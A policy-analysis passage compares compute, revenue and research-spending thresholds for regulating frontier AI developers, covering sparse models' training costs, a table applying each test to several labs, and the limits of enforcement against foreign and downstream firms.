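The effect of a spending test depends on which costs it counts. A test based on the cost of one training run is a compute threshold in dollars, and sparsity lowers that cost roughly as much as it lowers the operation count. Pre-training Marin 535B-A23B took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 23 billion active parameters × 18 trillion tokens), which comes to about $1.7 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. At the same prices, Kimi K3 would have cost about $14 million if Moonshot used 31 trillion tokens. Both costs are far below the $100 million condition in New York's original bill.

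Annual research spending is much harder to lower through sparsity. It includes salaries, experiments and failed runs, which DeepSeek left out of its $5.6 million figure for V3. A company that saves money on one run can also spend it on the next, leaving its annual total unchanged.

Revenue is easier to check, at least for listed companies, but it has little to do with AI. Alibaba earns most of its money from online shopping, and a supermarket chain can have billions in revenue. A revenue test therefore needs a second condition to identify AI developers. California and New York use a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so their tests still have the problem with sparse models.

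The table shows how each test would apply on its own. The $1 billion level is illustrative, and the revenue and spending entries are judgements based on each organisation's size.

| Developer and model | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | AI research spending above $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, most Claude models of 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.8 2.4T | Almost certainly not | Yes | Very likely |
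| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | Very probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Marin, 535B-A23B | No | No | No |

Developer-based tests would cover the large companies that the operation count misses. They are least certain to cover specialist firms like DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose sparse models prompted much of the debate. This is because a company that gives its weights away may earn little from a model that millions use. Counting affiliates, as both state laws do, could change the result for DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer.

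Developer-based triggers are also hard to apply to foreign companies. A regulator in Sacramento or Brussels can look up Alibaba's revenue in its published accounts, but would have to take a private Chinese company's word for its research budget. If the company has no staff or assets in the jurisdiction, the regulator may be unable to collect a fine. The EU can still order a model withdrawn from its market, which would stop commercial hosts from offering an open model but would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

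Duties under an entity-based law also don't transfer to other companies that build on a developer's weights. Cursor built Composer 2 on the weights of Moonshot's Kimi, but duties on Moonshot would not have extended to Composer 2. The law would have covered Cursor only if Cursor met the criteria itself. A small company that fine-tuned the same weights for hacking would probably fall below any spending or revenue threshold, and only a test of the resulting model would show what it could do.
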